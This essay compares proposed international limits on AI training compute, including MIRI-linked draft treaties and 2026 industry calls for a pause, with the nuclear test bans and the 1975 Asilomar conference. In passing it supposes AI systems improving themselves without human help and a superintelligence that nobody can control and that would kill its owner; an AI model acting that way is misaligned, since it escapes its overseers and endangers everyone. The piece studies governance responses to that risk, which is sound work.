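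The Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved towards treaty work in these years. In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by two members of its Technical Governance Team (Barnett and Scher, 2025), proposed a two-step plan. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work on demand. A global halt would follow when there was political will, and might last decades. People who doubt the danger can support the first step without committing to the second.

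### The treaty drafted for the 2025 book

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that human extinction will result if anyone uses anything like current methods to build artificial superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The book's website has a model treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its drafters say that they are not policymakers and that readers should treat the numbers as guesses. In November four members of the governance team published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which kept the numbers and changed who would be in charge.

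| | Miotti, November 2023 | Book treaty, 2025 | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | Below 10^21 FLOP | Below 10^22 | Below 10^22 |
| Allowed with supervision | 10^21 to 10^24 | 10^22 to 10^24; the agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval | 10^22 to 10^24; US and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing, on site |
| Banned | Above 10^24 | Above 10^24 | Above 10^24 |
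| Models already above the line | Possession and use banned | Outside the ban; further training capped at 10^23 | Outside the ban; further training capped at 10^23 |
| Who can move the lines | A yearly conference, later an agency | The agency's head for 30 days, then a 15-member council | The agency's head for 30 days, then the United States and China together |

Both 2025 texts allow the agency to approve exceptions above the line, for instance for medical technology or self-driving cars.

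The cap of 10^23 on further training covers the work developers do on a model after its main run, which a simple compute cap would miss. The limit applies to each run, so a developer might try a string of runs just below it. Under Scher and colleagues' version, however, each of those runs would need written approval, and inspectors could refuse it.

The November version also changed who makes decisions under the agreement. The book treaty gives each member state one vote in a conference and reserves five of the council's fifteen seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues start with a council of two, the United States and China, each with a veto. This is closer to the 1974 test ban, a treaty between two governments, than to the 1996 ban, which any one of 44 states can keep out of force.

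### What the drafters take from the test bans

Scher and colleagues follow nearly every article with a note on precedent. Several of these notes cite the test bans, each for a different purpose.

Scher and colleagues discuss the 1974 ban alongside the article on training. They argue that treaties often state limits as numbers because this heads off disputes about what words mean. They cite the ban's 150-kiloton cap, which they say was meant to, and did, "at least somewhat hinder" the development of larger city-destroying warheads. They draw a parallel with AI, where more capable models, like more powerful warheads, have taken more of the measured quantity to create. They also argue that a numerical limit lowers the risk of a developer accidentally crossing an unknown danger line. This benefit has no nuclear counterpart, because a bomb doesn't acquire abilities its designer didn't plan, even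 if its yield is unexpected.

The paper cites other treaties as precedents for a limit below what developers have already done. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union phased out more than four thousand warheads each. The 1974 ban would have been the better precedent too. Both powers had already tested above 150 kilotons, and the ban stopped them from doing so again without taking away any weapons. The draft would likewise let people keep using existing models. By the paper's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

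The 1963 ban supports an option that the draft text leaves out. The draft gives states 120 days to bring every sizeable cluster of AI chips under monitoring. Scher and colleagues say that governments could instead start with the largest data centres and work down as their ability to find small ones improved. They cite the 1963 treaty as a case of negotiators banning what they could check, since it allowed underground tests because those were hard to detect. (The 1996 ban appears only as one of several treaties with rules on satellites and other remote monitoring.)

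The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets a state withdraw over the same "extraordinary events" as the 1963 ban, but makes that right much less useful. A departing state must give twelve months' notice instead of three, and must hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that time. The other parties can still act against it after it leaves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond anything they readily found in past treaties.

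Scher and colleagues write that precedent shows a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective", and they rest the case for effectiveness on arguments about AI itself. Scher (2025) had made the point more plainly in a talk that August, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* He wanted the audience to conclude that an AI treaty was not a crazy idea, because governments had done somewhat similar things before, but not that it was normal or that anyone knew how to do it. He then listed differences between AI and the earlier cases, among them that private companies build AI, that the same models are useful and dangerous, and that the world does not yet see AI as dangerous in the way it sees nuclear or chemical weapons.

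The drafters use the precedents as evidence that restraint is possible and as a source of treaty provisions. They do not use them to predict that an AI treaty would succeed because a test ban did.

### 150 kilotons and 10^24 FLOP

Unlike kilotons, which measure a bomb's explosive yield, FLOP totals measure the computation used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities, but they settle for limiting computation because nobody can confidently predict capabilities before training.

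The unit also needs more careful definition than a kiloton does. Miotti counted operations on 32-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues count 16-bit equivalents or the total number of operations in whatever format the developer uses, whichever is higher, so the two limits of 10^24 differ slightly. Using the higher count prevents a developer from switching to 8-bit arithmetic and counting each operation as half.

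One practical advantage of FLOP is that a developer can count operations in advance and stop a run at a chosen total, so a compute cap has less need of the 1974 treaty's allowance for slight breaches. The 2025 drafts presume that any unauthorised development in breach of the training limits aims at superintelligence. Under Scher and colleagues' text, the response to such work can escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware.

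Neither number matches the danger perfectly. Explosive yield is a poor measure of a warhead's military value. By a standard rule of thumb, a warhead's power to destroy a hardened target such as a missile silo is proportional to its yield raised to the power 2/3, divided by the square of the distance by which it misses. Halving the miss distance therefore has the same effect as multiplying the yield by eight, so a 150-kiloton warhead on a missile twice as accurate is as effective against a silo as a 1,200-kiloton warhead on the original missile. Missile engineers could thus get around part of the limit's purpose without a large test. The limit still restricted yield, though, because better accuracy does not make a 150-kiloton explosion any bigger.

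Training computation is a looser guide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. That is 500 times the limit:

5 × 10^26 ÷ 10^24 = 500

The largest underground nuclear test, in Alaska in 1971, had a yield of just under 5,000 kilotons, about 33 times the limit that followed three years later. By the same measure, the proposed AI cap is a much deeper cut. Scher and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip they use as a yardstick, would reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in just under three hours. At the same rate, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 58 days.

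The factor of 500 exaggerates how far the limit would set developers back. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and describe it as near the state of the art in August 2025. That is about 170 times less than the estimate for Grok 4, released the same summer. Grok 4 was the stronger model, but both were fairly close to the state of the art despite the large difference in compute. The limit therefore looks like a large setback when compared with Grok 4 but a small one when compared with DeepSeek-V3.

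The bigger problem is that the FLOP limit would become less restrictive as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite research which found that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP would, after *t* years, match what a run of 3^*t* × 10^24 FLOP could do when the treaty began. Grok 4's training used about 500 times the limit, and 3^*t* reaches 500 at *t* ≈ 5.7. Less than six years after the treaty began, a developer could therefore lawfully train a model as capable as one that had needed Grok 4's computation.

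The lower threshold would fail sooner. Training that once took 10^24 FLOP would take 10^22 after about 4.2 years, and runs below 10^22 need no approval. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. The average rate of progress also hides sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about 7.2 on its own, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

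All the drafts allow for this by letting officials lower the limits. Lowering them fast enough would be harder, because a limit that kept capability constant would have to fall by two thirds every year, and each reduction would bring smaller and cheaper groups of chips under supervision. The 150-kiloton limit negotiated in 1974, by contrast, needed no adjusting and was unchanged when the treaty entered into force sixteen years later.

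### Whether test bans held weapons back

The most obvious objection to borrowing from test bans is that they did not stop nuclear weapons from improving. Testing continued underground after 1963, and the 150-kiloton limit applied to tests, not to the weapons themselves. Around 1990 the United States began deploying the W88, a submarine-launched warhead with a yield of about 455 kilotons, three times that limit. Designers had learned enough from smaller tests and earlier large ones to trust it.

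The full halt to testing has probably done more to slow warhead development. Every nuclear-armed state but North Korea has kept to it since 1998, by the Carnegie Endowment's count (2024). The Arms Control Association supports the treaty, but its *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) says only that the taboo on testing "impedes" the development of more advanced warheads. Scher and colleagues want to stop the technology itself from advancing, which none of the three bans did, and the two bans they cite for limits and stages left weapons designers the most room.

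One difference between the technologies strengthens the campaigners' case for a training cap. A nuclear test checks a weapon that is already built, and a confident designer can do without it. The United States had never tested the type of bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. A training run produces the model, so a developer who cannot carry out the run has no model to deploy. In this respect a training cap is more like a ban on making warheads above a certain size than a ban on testing them.

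Algorithms remain a loophole, as underground testing did after the 1963 test ban, and the drafters try to close it. They argue that arms control treaties such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty contain an existing threat, whereas theirs must prevent a new one. A non-member that builds a few bombs adds to a danger that has existed since 1945, but in their view a non-member that builds one superintelligence has done as much harm as a nuclear war. The closest precedent they find for banning a weapon in advance is a protocol against lasers designed to blind people, which they concede does not try to prevent testing or accidental development.

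They therefore restrict research as well as training. States would have to control or prohibit work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways of spreading a training run across many sites, and on faster AI chips. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but is necessary here, because computation and algorithms both drive progress, and limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. None of the three nuclear test bans placed comparable limits on research. Weapons laboratories stayed open, and physicists kept studying how warheads work.

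For this part of the treaty, the drafters turn to other precedents, including Asilomar. They cite the 1975 conference as evidence that scientists may agree to prohibitions on research when they face novel threats they are not sure they can contain, and they correctly list two of the experiments it ruled out. This is a more accurate use of the conference than the Future of Life Institute's in 2023, but the treaty would go much further than Asilomar did. The biologists' short list of prohibitions was voluntary and left most of their field free to work, whereas the treaty would stop the main line of progress in AI for as long as necessary, with penalties set by law. A second precedent, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, is closer in severity. It made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produced it, and the courts have never settled whether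 that is constitutional.

Scher regards the research ban as one of the plan's weak points because it is hard for one country to check that another is observing it. If some research continued despite the ban, the yearly gains described above would resume, perhaps more slowly. The treaty would then resemble the 1963 ban more than its drafters want, since large training runs would stop but less visible progress would continue. Such a treaty could still be worth having, because cutting the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold would stretch the 5.7 years to about fifteen.

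Critics also see a difference in what the parties would give up. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* (2026), another LessWrong post, argues that nobody wants a bomb powerful enough to make the Earth uninhabitable, but people will never decide that AI is intelligent enough. This helps explain why the superpowers accepted a cap on test yields in 1974. Both already had warheads larger than they had much use for, so they gave up little. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would limit what companies and governments most want more of.

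Scher replies that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its owner along with everyone else, so no state has a reason to want one first. If that is true, the treaty asks governments to give up something worthless to them, and agreement should be easier than it was in 1963 or 1974. But a government that expects to control its superintelligence will see the treaty as a demand to give up the largest strategic advantage in history. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

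For that reason, they offer a staged route that begins with joint declarations and shared information about data centres and ends with the training ban. They point out that arms control has usually developed in stages, as the test bans did, with 33 years between the partial ban of 1963 and the comprehensive one of 1996. They also warn that delay spreads AI chips more widely and makes monitoring harder, and that once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. If efficiency tripled every year, it would increase several quadrillion-fold over 33 years, so a limit that took that long to negotiate would come far too late.

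## The 2026 calls for a slowdown and the return of both comparisons

In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. In the summer of 2026, frontier AI companies began asking for a way to slow down. Journalists and analysts soon returned to comparisons with the 1975 Asilomar conference and nuclear arms control, but the companies made little use of either.

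### From Anthropic's statement to the Senate floor

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that AI systems might soon design and build their own successors without human help, which it calls recursive self-improvement. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". They said this would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, with each able to check the others. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought that stopping alone would achieve much less, because it would only change which company was in front.

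This was a call for an option to pause, but that qualification got lost about as quickly as it had in 1974 and 2023. The next day Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause in AI development". It added that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which made several critics doubt its motives.

On 28 July, staff at the leading laboratories published the second text, a letter of a few sentences called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fortune counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By early August, the programmer Simon Willison put the number at 1,324. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi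 Mowshowitz reprinted the text and stressed that its signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. He also reprinted Andrew Trask's rough estimate, based on staff numbers on LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The 2023 letter had responded to an earlier "at some point" from OpenAI by saying that the point was now. Three years later, OpenAI still placed it in the future. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more urgent the next day, when he said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

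Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

President Trump did not back the calls for a slowdown. On the morning of his meeting with Xi Jinping in late September, he posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence exactly where it was, and that China took the same position. VirasoroVirtual's *Ro Khanna pide un tratado entre EE.UU. y China* (2026), a Spanish-language report based on The Verge's coverage, gives the post as an example of how Trump and his allies resist most regulation and agreements, though taken literally it could describe a freeze.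 Around the same time, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, warned about losing the AI race to China.

Members of Congress then took up the demand in stronger terms than the companies had. Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on China, wanted a treaty with Beijing that would forbid recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported that he was also preparing a domestic bill with a temporary ban. On 1 October, Khanna (2026), in *US and China can't afford an AI arms race*, listed a global pause on superintelligence among five parts of such a treaty, though he conceded that it was unlikely to happen soon. International Business Times' *Sanders to Declare AI a 'National Emergency' on Senate Floor* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was due to call AI a national emergency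 on 2 December and demand a pause on advanced systems. Anthropic had asked for the option of a pause six months earlier.

### The precedents the companies chose

Neither Anthropic's June statement nor the July letter cites Asilomar or a test ban. Favaro and Clark mention missile silos, which they say are much harder to hide than a training run. The only treaty they mention is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their ground-launched missiles of a certain range and let each other's inspectors watch. They cite it only as evidence that states can learn to verify limits on a complex technology, and they add that such arrangements took decades to build. The talks on that treaty took about six years, so "decades" must include earlier arms control. The treaty is also an imperfect precedent, since the United States left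 it in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

The July letter contains no historical examples. The omission makes sense because the employees were asking for the means of stopping, and past cases of restraint do little to show how anyone would build those. The 2023 signatories, who wanted laboratories to stop, had listed technologies that society had stopped. One signatory of the July letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the race to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" in a separate comment, but he was describing the danger rather than a remedy.

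The history of the test bans includes a closer precedent. In the summer of 1958, before governments had agreed to any ban, scientists from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva to work out how one might be monitored, and agreed on a network of control posts. Political talks began that autumn but failed over inspections. The *Pacing the Frontier* signatories could cite this as evidence that technical preparation can come before political will, though their critics could reply that the preparation did not produce a comprehensive ban.

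The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that opposes a pause, had made nearly the same point about Anthropic's plan to research verification. It had concluded from its own attempt to set up a neutral international body for tracing cyberattacks that the obstacle was getting rival states to commit, rather than working out what to do. It prefers another historical comparison, the US government's decision in the 1970s to treat encryption as a weapon, which was followed by decades of effort to keep strong encryption from civilians.

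Signatories of the July 2026 letter include people who design and run AI training runs, as Berg's committee in 1974 included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, while most of the 2023 signatories had no training run to cancel. But like the 2023 signatories, the AI employees gave nothing up by signing, whereas the biologists' deferral began when they published it. The employees explained that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They had also addressed their request to a government whose president turned out not to want what they asked for, whereas the NIH had acted on the biologists' request.

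### Three writers on Asilomar

The best-known use of Asilomar in 2026 was probably a story on Planet Money, the economics programme of the US public broadcaster NPR. In late October, Fountain (2026) asked in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* whether AI leaders could follow the biologists' example. He framed the slowdown as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. According to *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause*, the version that the Boston station WBUR distributed, the biologists solved a similar problem by working out at Asilomar how to pause until safety practices were in place.

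This repeats a historical error in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 FAQ, which also confused the Asilomar conference with the pause. ("Gene editing" also came later than the DNA-joining technique that worried Berg.) The economic framing is more useful, and it shows where the comparison is weak.

Suppose a pause that everyone keeps is worth *M* to a laboratory, and secretly continuing while the others pause is worth *L*. If *L* is greater than *M*, each laboratory does best by cheating, whatever it promises. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the Axios headline. If *M* is greater than *L*, a laboratory will pause as long as it trusts the others to pause, and economists call this an assurance game. Anthropic's pledge to pause if its rivals verifiably do so amounts to a claim that, for Anthropic, *M* is greater than *L*.

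The biologists of 1974 seem to have been in an assurance game. A biologist who broke the moratorium would have gained a few months' start on two types of experiment, and many biologists feared the hazard themselves. A published letter was therefore enough, without inspectors or penalties. Favaro and Clark describe a more difficult situation for AI, where the incentive to defect quietly is "enormous" because whoever continues could inherit the lead. If they are right about most laboratories, the biologists solved an easier problem than AI companies face.

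Checking alone would not close the gap. If a cheat is caught with probability *p* and then loses *F*, a laboratory keeps the pause only when

*pF* > *L* − *M*

Better verification raises *p*, but it deters nobody if *F* is zero and *L* exceeds *M*. The Internet Governance Project similarly argues that even if others could reliably detect a breach, they could not enforce a pause on a large and powerful state. This goes slightly too far, because the others can always resume their own training, and a cheat who valued the pause would then lose it. Whether that loss is enough to deter cheating depends on how far ahead the cheat is when the others notice.

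In *Moratorias a la ciencia*, the science columnist of the Spanish newspaper El Español drew the opposite lesson from the same history. He wrote that Amodei's September proposal, which he described as "a kind of moratorium", reminded him of Asilomar, but that the 1970s warning came from the National Academy of Sciences and scientists who knew the field well, while the 2026 warning came from extremely rich businessmen and concerned techniques that only their companies know and control. He still welcomed the proposal, and he feared the hold of business and geopolitics over AI more than anything else.

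The column overstates the contrast in who spoke up. Many who signed the July letter are working researchers, and the chief scientist of OpenAI is about as expert in his field as Berg was in his. The column's point about who controls the knowledge is stronger. By 1974 the method for joining DNA had been published and biologists in many laboratories could use it, so a scientist with no stake in a given experiment could still judge its risk. Outsiders cannot easily judge the risk of an unreleased AI model. The Academy, which had nothing to sell, could also lend the biologists its authority, and no institution played that role for AI in the summer of 2026.

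A writer from MIT proposed a different model in the Observer (2026). The essay opens with Anthropic's June admission that slowing down would probably be a good thing, and credits the biologists with pausing their own research before the Asilomar conference. But the writer finds more to learn from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where in the summer of 1976 the city argued over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for recombinant DNA. Cambridge set up an Experimentation Review Board whose members included a public health nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board let the work go ahead under safeguards much like those the scientists at Asilomar had recommended. The writer wants citizens' assemblies in town halls and libraries to do the same for AI.

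This answers Blue and Hogan, who had rejected Asilomar as a model because a small invited group decided for everyone. In Cambridge, ordinary residents weighed a technical risk and reached much the same answer as the experts. Cambridge is also a better precedent for a pause than the essay suggests, because the city council had asked for a halt to the riskier experiments while the board sat. The biologists' critics can therefore cite a temporary and partial stop imposed by a public body rather than the researchers.

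The claim that clear rules made Cambridge a centre of biotechnology is harder to accept as it stands. Harvard and MIT were there before the rules and would have attracted companies without them. A city also has more power over a laboratory building than over a training run, because Harvard could not easily move its biologists to another town, whereas an AI company can rent computers in another state or country. A citizens' assembly could advise on whether to slow down, but only a national government, or several, could act on the advice.

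### Three kinds of nuclear agreement

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons seldom have a test ban in mind. A *Foreign Affairs* essay by the nuclear policy specialists Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, which Minval published in Russian translation, collects some of the comparisons. Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Amodei recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his staff and has compared himself to the physicist Leo Szilárd, whose 1945 petition the Future of Life Institute's newsletter had described in 2023. Szilárd is an ambiguous model because he also helped start the bomb project with a 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. Altman often refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites.

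Comparisons between AI and nuclear governance predate 2026. Hatz's 2025 review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 scholarly works that draw explicitly on the nuclear field for lessons about AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had proposed an IAEA for AI, while Altman had suggested a body like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power stations. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also pointed to the IAEA, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. In 2026, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby called for an AI equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

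Khanna made a vaguer comparison on television on 20 September, likening his proposal to "an arms control agreement" and citing Ronald Reagan on the need to trust and verify (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). Reagan used a version of that line when he signed the 1987 missile treaty, which Anthropic had cited in June. "The world has done this before," Khanna added, without saying which agreement he meant.

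It matters which one, because the agreements bind different states and do different things.

| | What it restricts | Who has to hold back | An AI counterpart | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Possession of nuclear weapons | Every member except five recognised nuclear powers | Only approved states may own the most advanced chips or models | Another state gets the bomb |
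| IAEA inspections | Diversion of nuclear material to weapons | Mainly states without nuclear weapons | An international body inspects data centres | Inspectors miss a diversion |
| Test bans, 1963, 1974 and 1996 | Test explosions | Every party, including the nuclear powers that joined | A compute cap that covers every developer | A party tests beyond the limit |

The third column matters most for a pause. In 2026 the developers who would have to stop first were in the United States and China, which are both among the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. The IAEA inspects only the civilian sites that these five states choose to offer. An exact copy of either arrangement would not be a pause, because it would restrain countries that are behind in AI but not the leaders. Some people want that kind of arrangement. Panda and LaRoche cite a proposal by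 Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, under which only states with good enough domestic regulation could own powerful chips.

The test bans restricted the leading nuclear powers' own tests, which makes them the closest nuclear precedent for what Khanna and Sanders want. Neither cited a test ban in these appeals. PauseAI and the treaty drafters of 2023–2025 had been more careful, although they too drew on several agreements at once.

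The IAEA does not police the nuclear test bans. The 1996 treaty has its own organisation for that. A proposal for "an IAEA for AI" to enforce a limit on training therefore combines inspectors modelled on one regime with a rule modelled on another. That may be a sensible design, but the IAEA's record is then little evidence of how well the limit would work.

### Which objections reach the test bans

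The conservative Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, written in August, is a clear case of an argument that hits one agreement and misses another. Its subtitle declares that a nonproliferation treaty did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons and will not rein in AI. There were five recognised nuclear states when the treaty was ratified, and four more have since acquired the bomb. American protection, in this account, did more than the treaty to keep allies from building weapons, and North Korea and Pakistan were undeterred. (The count should probably be three, since most historians think Israel had a weapon by about 1967, before the treaty existed.)

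This argument is reasonable against Mallaby's proposal but weak against a pause, which is what the headline attacks. The number of nuclear states measures the success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A test ban should be judged mainly by whether it limits explosions, and the bans did better on that measure, since the parties to the 1963 treaty stopped testing in the atmosphere.

The separation is not complete, however, because governments also wanted test bans to slow the spread of weapons. Panda and LaRoche quote President Kennedy's 1963 forecast that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so, which he made while explaining why he kept working for a test ban. Three of the newcomers on the Free Beacon's list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, have tested weapons and have not signed the 1996 ban. An opponent of a pause could fairly argue from this that the states most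 determined to go ahead stay outside such agreements. That objection is stronger against a worldwide AI treaty than against an agreement that needs only the United States and China to begin with, as Dean Ball of OpenAI suggested when he signed the July letter.

The Free Beacon also objects that unilateral disarmament does not work, an argument against a bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to outlaw new AI computing capacity in the United States. The test bans were mutual, so they do not help defend that bill. The separate Soviet and American halts to testing in 1990 and 1992 are a partial precedent for restraint by one side. But both countries had already run hundreds of tests and the Cold War was ending, so a government in the middle of a race could take little reassurance from these halts.

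The other objection does not depend on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would apply to any cap. It is that cyberattacks are constant, so no sane leader would give up advanced tools for defence in the hope that someone else would punish the attacker. A training cap would leave existing tools in use but block better ones. The parties to the 1963 test ban did not face quite this choice, because they could keep improving their weapons through underground tests.

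Panda and LaRoche are more sympathetic to the people they criticise. They accept that AI and nuclear technology are both powerful, hard to control and can be used for good or harm. They object that the comparison makes nuclear governance look more successful than it was and hides how much harder AI will be to govern.

Much of the first objection also concerns the spread of weapons. Several states gave up their programmes for reasons that had little to do with the treaty. South Korea and Taiwan did so under American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil after they became democracies. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria. South Africa built six warheads before dismantling them. China and France, two of the five recognised nuclear powers, joined the treaty only in 1992. The rest of the objection concerns nuclear war. Panda and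 LaRoche argue that luck played a large part in the 81 years without one, citing the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo.

None of this is strong evidence against the test bans, which could not have prevented a submarine captain from firing. Panda and LaRoche mention the bans in a single clause, grouping them with summits and the hotline between Washington and Moscow as part of one "nuclear order". They then judge that order by how many states have the bomb and whether anyone has used it. They are describing how other people tell the story, so they are not solely responsible for combining these measures. But the conclusion that the order was incomplete and lucky does not show that limits on testing failed.

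Their second objection goes further, because it rests on features of AI and not on the record of any treaty. They list these differences:

- Governments can track and account for nuclear materials far more easily than the components of AI.
- States developed nuclear weapons and still control them, whereas private companies with commercial motives build most AI.
- Nuclear technology has a fairly narrow range of uses, and AI is entering almost every part of the economy and of security.
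- The threat from AI is still abstract to most people, and no event has yet turned fear into political action as the use of the bomb did in 1945.

Gibbons quotes another difference from the same essay, that the nuclear world has no equivalent to the public release of "a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". Each of these differences, if it holds, could weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA as precedents, and a test ban too. The last one matters least for a training cap, which would apply before there was a model to release.

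LaRoche and Panda (2026) added in a 9 October podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than aiming for international frameworks. The history of the test bans gives them some support, since the US Senate rejected the 1996 treaty. In 1963, however, the three governments could simply tell their own weapons laboratories to stop. A US president who wanted to keep a promise about training runs would first need power over private companies, which would probably require a new law.

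In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), an essay for the security policy site War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons looks at three uses of the nuclear comparison that don't involve arms control treaties. On command, a US president alone can order a nuclear launch, but voters choose the president and Congress can impeach one, while nobody elected the heads of AI companies who decide when to release a model. On safety, armed forces keep warheads in close custody, whereas AI companies earn money by spreading their models widely. The third use is the talk of a new Manhattan Project, a phrase that a congressional commission and the US energy secretary have both used to argue for speed.

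That last use deserves more attention in the debate about a pause, because people who want to go faster cite the same nuclear history. So do people who doubt the companies' sincerity. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, answered Anthropic's June statement with "You compare it to nukes" and complained that the company then races ahead anyway, Outlook Business reported. Gibbons ends up close to the slowdown camp, since her objections to the comparison lead her to suggest delaying the release of more capable models and strictly limiting recursive self-improvement.

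Mark Daley did use the test ban itself in *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026). Early in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government would accept, and that no technical expert had produced either. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that August left out the underground tests that the inspections were meant to check.

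Daley calls his analogy "methodological, not strategic". He uses the 1963 test ban to think about how an AI agreement might be checked, and does not argue that the superpowers' restraint makes restraint over AI likely. He thinks AI may lack the bargain behind some arms control, which worked partly because each side accepted rough equality with the other. A state that expects a lead in AI to last has little reason to accept even monitoring. His test case is therefore weaker than a cap. Washington and Beijing would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let a joint body monitor them, but both could keep building larger models.

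## The commercial stakes then and now

Panda and LaRoche's point that private companies build most AI is also the usual objection to the comparison with Asilomar. The biologists of 1974 competed for discoveries and could still publish after waiting seven months, but a company that waits may lose its customers and the investors who fund its next model. The Conversation's *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), published days after the September calls for a slowdown and republished by Homeland Security News Wire, makes the same argument: "Scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely hold back."

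Investors make the objection stronger. Peter Singlehurst's firm, Baillie Gifford, invested roughly $1.5 billion in Anthropic before its shares went on sale. He told reporters that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier". If he is right, a company that stops training while others continue gives up the value its shareholders invested to get.

The Conversation's example is the Boeing 737 Max, where pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. This is good evidence against relying on companies to restrain themselves. But aviation authorities then grounded the aircraft around the world, and it did not return to passenger service in the United States until late 2020. Regulators forced Boeing to stop deliveries even though it had shareholders, a long order book and a rival that kept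 selling throughout. They used powers they already had, and acted only after people had died.

### Cohen and Boyer's patent and the race for insulin

The biologists had some money at stake. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer signed Berg's letter in July 1974 and applied for a patent on their DNA method the same year, as Cernea Clark (2025) notes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Stanford filed the application jointly with the University of California in November, during the moratorium and about a week before the legal deadline. Two of the eleven signers therefore stood to earn their universities a large income from the technology they had asked others to use with care.

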